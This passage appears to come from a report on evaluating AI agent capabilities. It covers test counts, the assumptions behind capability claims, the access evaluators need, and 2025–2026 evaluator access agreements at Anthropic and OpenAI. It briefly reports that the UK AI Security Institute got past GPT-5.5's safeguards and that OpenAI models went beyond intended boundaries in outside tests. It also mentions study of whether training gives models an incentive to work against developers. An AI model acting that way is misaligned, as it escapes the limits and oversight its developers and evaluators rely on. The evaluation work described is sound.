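Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a binary string is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If the assessor knows that a program computes some parity function, 20 random tests will miss a wrong function about once in a million.

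The descriptions in capability discovery work in a similar way. Suppose the agent's success might depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, which makes about a million combinations. If failure could occur in any single combination, the assessor would have to test them all. But if the precondition is a simple list of required facts, 21 runs are enough. The assessor finds one state in which the agent succeeds, then changes one fact at a time. If a change makes the agent fail, that fact is part of the precondition. This method requires that the same starting state always gives the same result, and that the assessor can change each fact separately.

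An agent that fails only when five particular facts change together would pass all 21 tests. Verma and colleagues' expressibility assumption excludes such an agent because it requires that some description in the user's vocabulary fit exactly, and no simple list of required facts describes this agent.

A smaller vocabulary can let an assessor test every combination of facts. Four true-or-false facts give at most 16 combinations. If each combination always gives the same result, 16 runs can even show that the agent can't reach a goal from any of them. If results vary, 300 clean runs for each combination would take 4,800 runs. In both cases, the assessor has to assume that the four facts capture everything relevant.

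Tests can show that an assumption is false:

| Assumption | What the assessor can infer from it | How to look for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Expressibility | Results for untested combinations of facts | Predict the results in new, randomly chosen states and count the errors |
| Local connectivity | Results from other detailed states with the same description | Search the simulator for routes between such states, and run the agent from several of them |
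| Fixed results | The result of repeating a run | Repeat runs from the same saved state |
| Accurate simulator | Results in the real environment | Repeat a sample of runs there |
| The agent attempts every task | Inability from failure | Reword failed tasks or allow more time |

However, passing these checks supports an assumption only up to a certain error rate. If 300 predictions in random new states are all correct, the description is probably wrong in fewer than 1% of such states. The agent may still have an ability that appears only in those rare states. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a guarantee state the assumptions about the task family that the guarantee depends on.

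### The access an assessor needs

To apply these methods, an assessor needs five things:

| Access | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Many runs of the version in use | To estimate rates and look for rare results |
| Resets, including the agent's memory and stored skills | To keep one run from influencing the next |
| State readings | To check every predicate before and after a run |
| A faithful simulator | To set up unusual or dangerous situations |
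| Notice of updates | To know when a description may be out of date |

The assessor also has to record the conditions of each test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the system's name and version, whether it has had extra training, its settings and tools, and any limits on the text or queries it may use.

An assessor can run many language-model agents on a virtual machine, as Bühler and colleagues did, and so provide the resets, state readings and simulator. But only the developer can provide the exact version of the agent in use and warn of changes to it.

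Outside evaluators don't always get access to the final version of a model. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI claims to have fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that some outside tests use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. A success in such a test shows that the model can do the task in that configuration, but not how often the public version would do it. OpenAI also reports that model activity went beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. A simulator for a capable agent therefore has to be secure as well as realistic.

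### What developers have granted

Access widened considerably between 2025 and late 2026. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

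Anthropic's October 2026 terms appear in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published after an agreement on 16 November:

| Evaluator | Access | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
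| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people have four months with selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |

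Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge redactions. Apollo can explain how redactions or a refused attestation limit its conclusions. OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

These terms go beyond the five kinds of access in some respects. An assessor can use training data to see which situations a model has practised, and saved versions from different stages of training to see when a behaviour appeared. Someone who can only run the finished model has neither. Apollo plans to use such evidence to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, which would be hard to establish from test runs alone.

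But a four-month assessment can't cover later updates, and so far Anthropic has given employee-level access only to METR. thezvi argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September, which was to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence.
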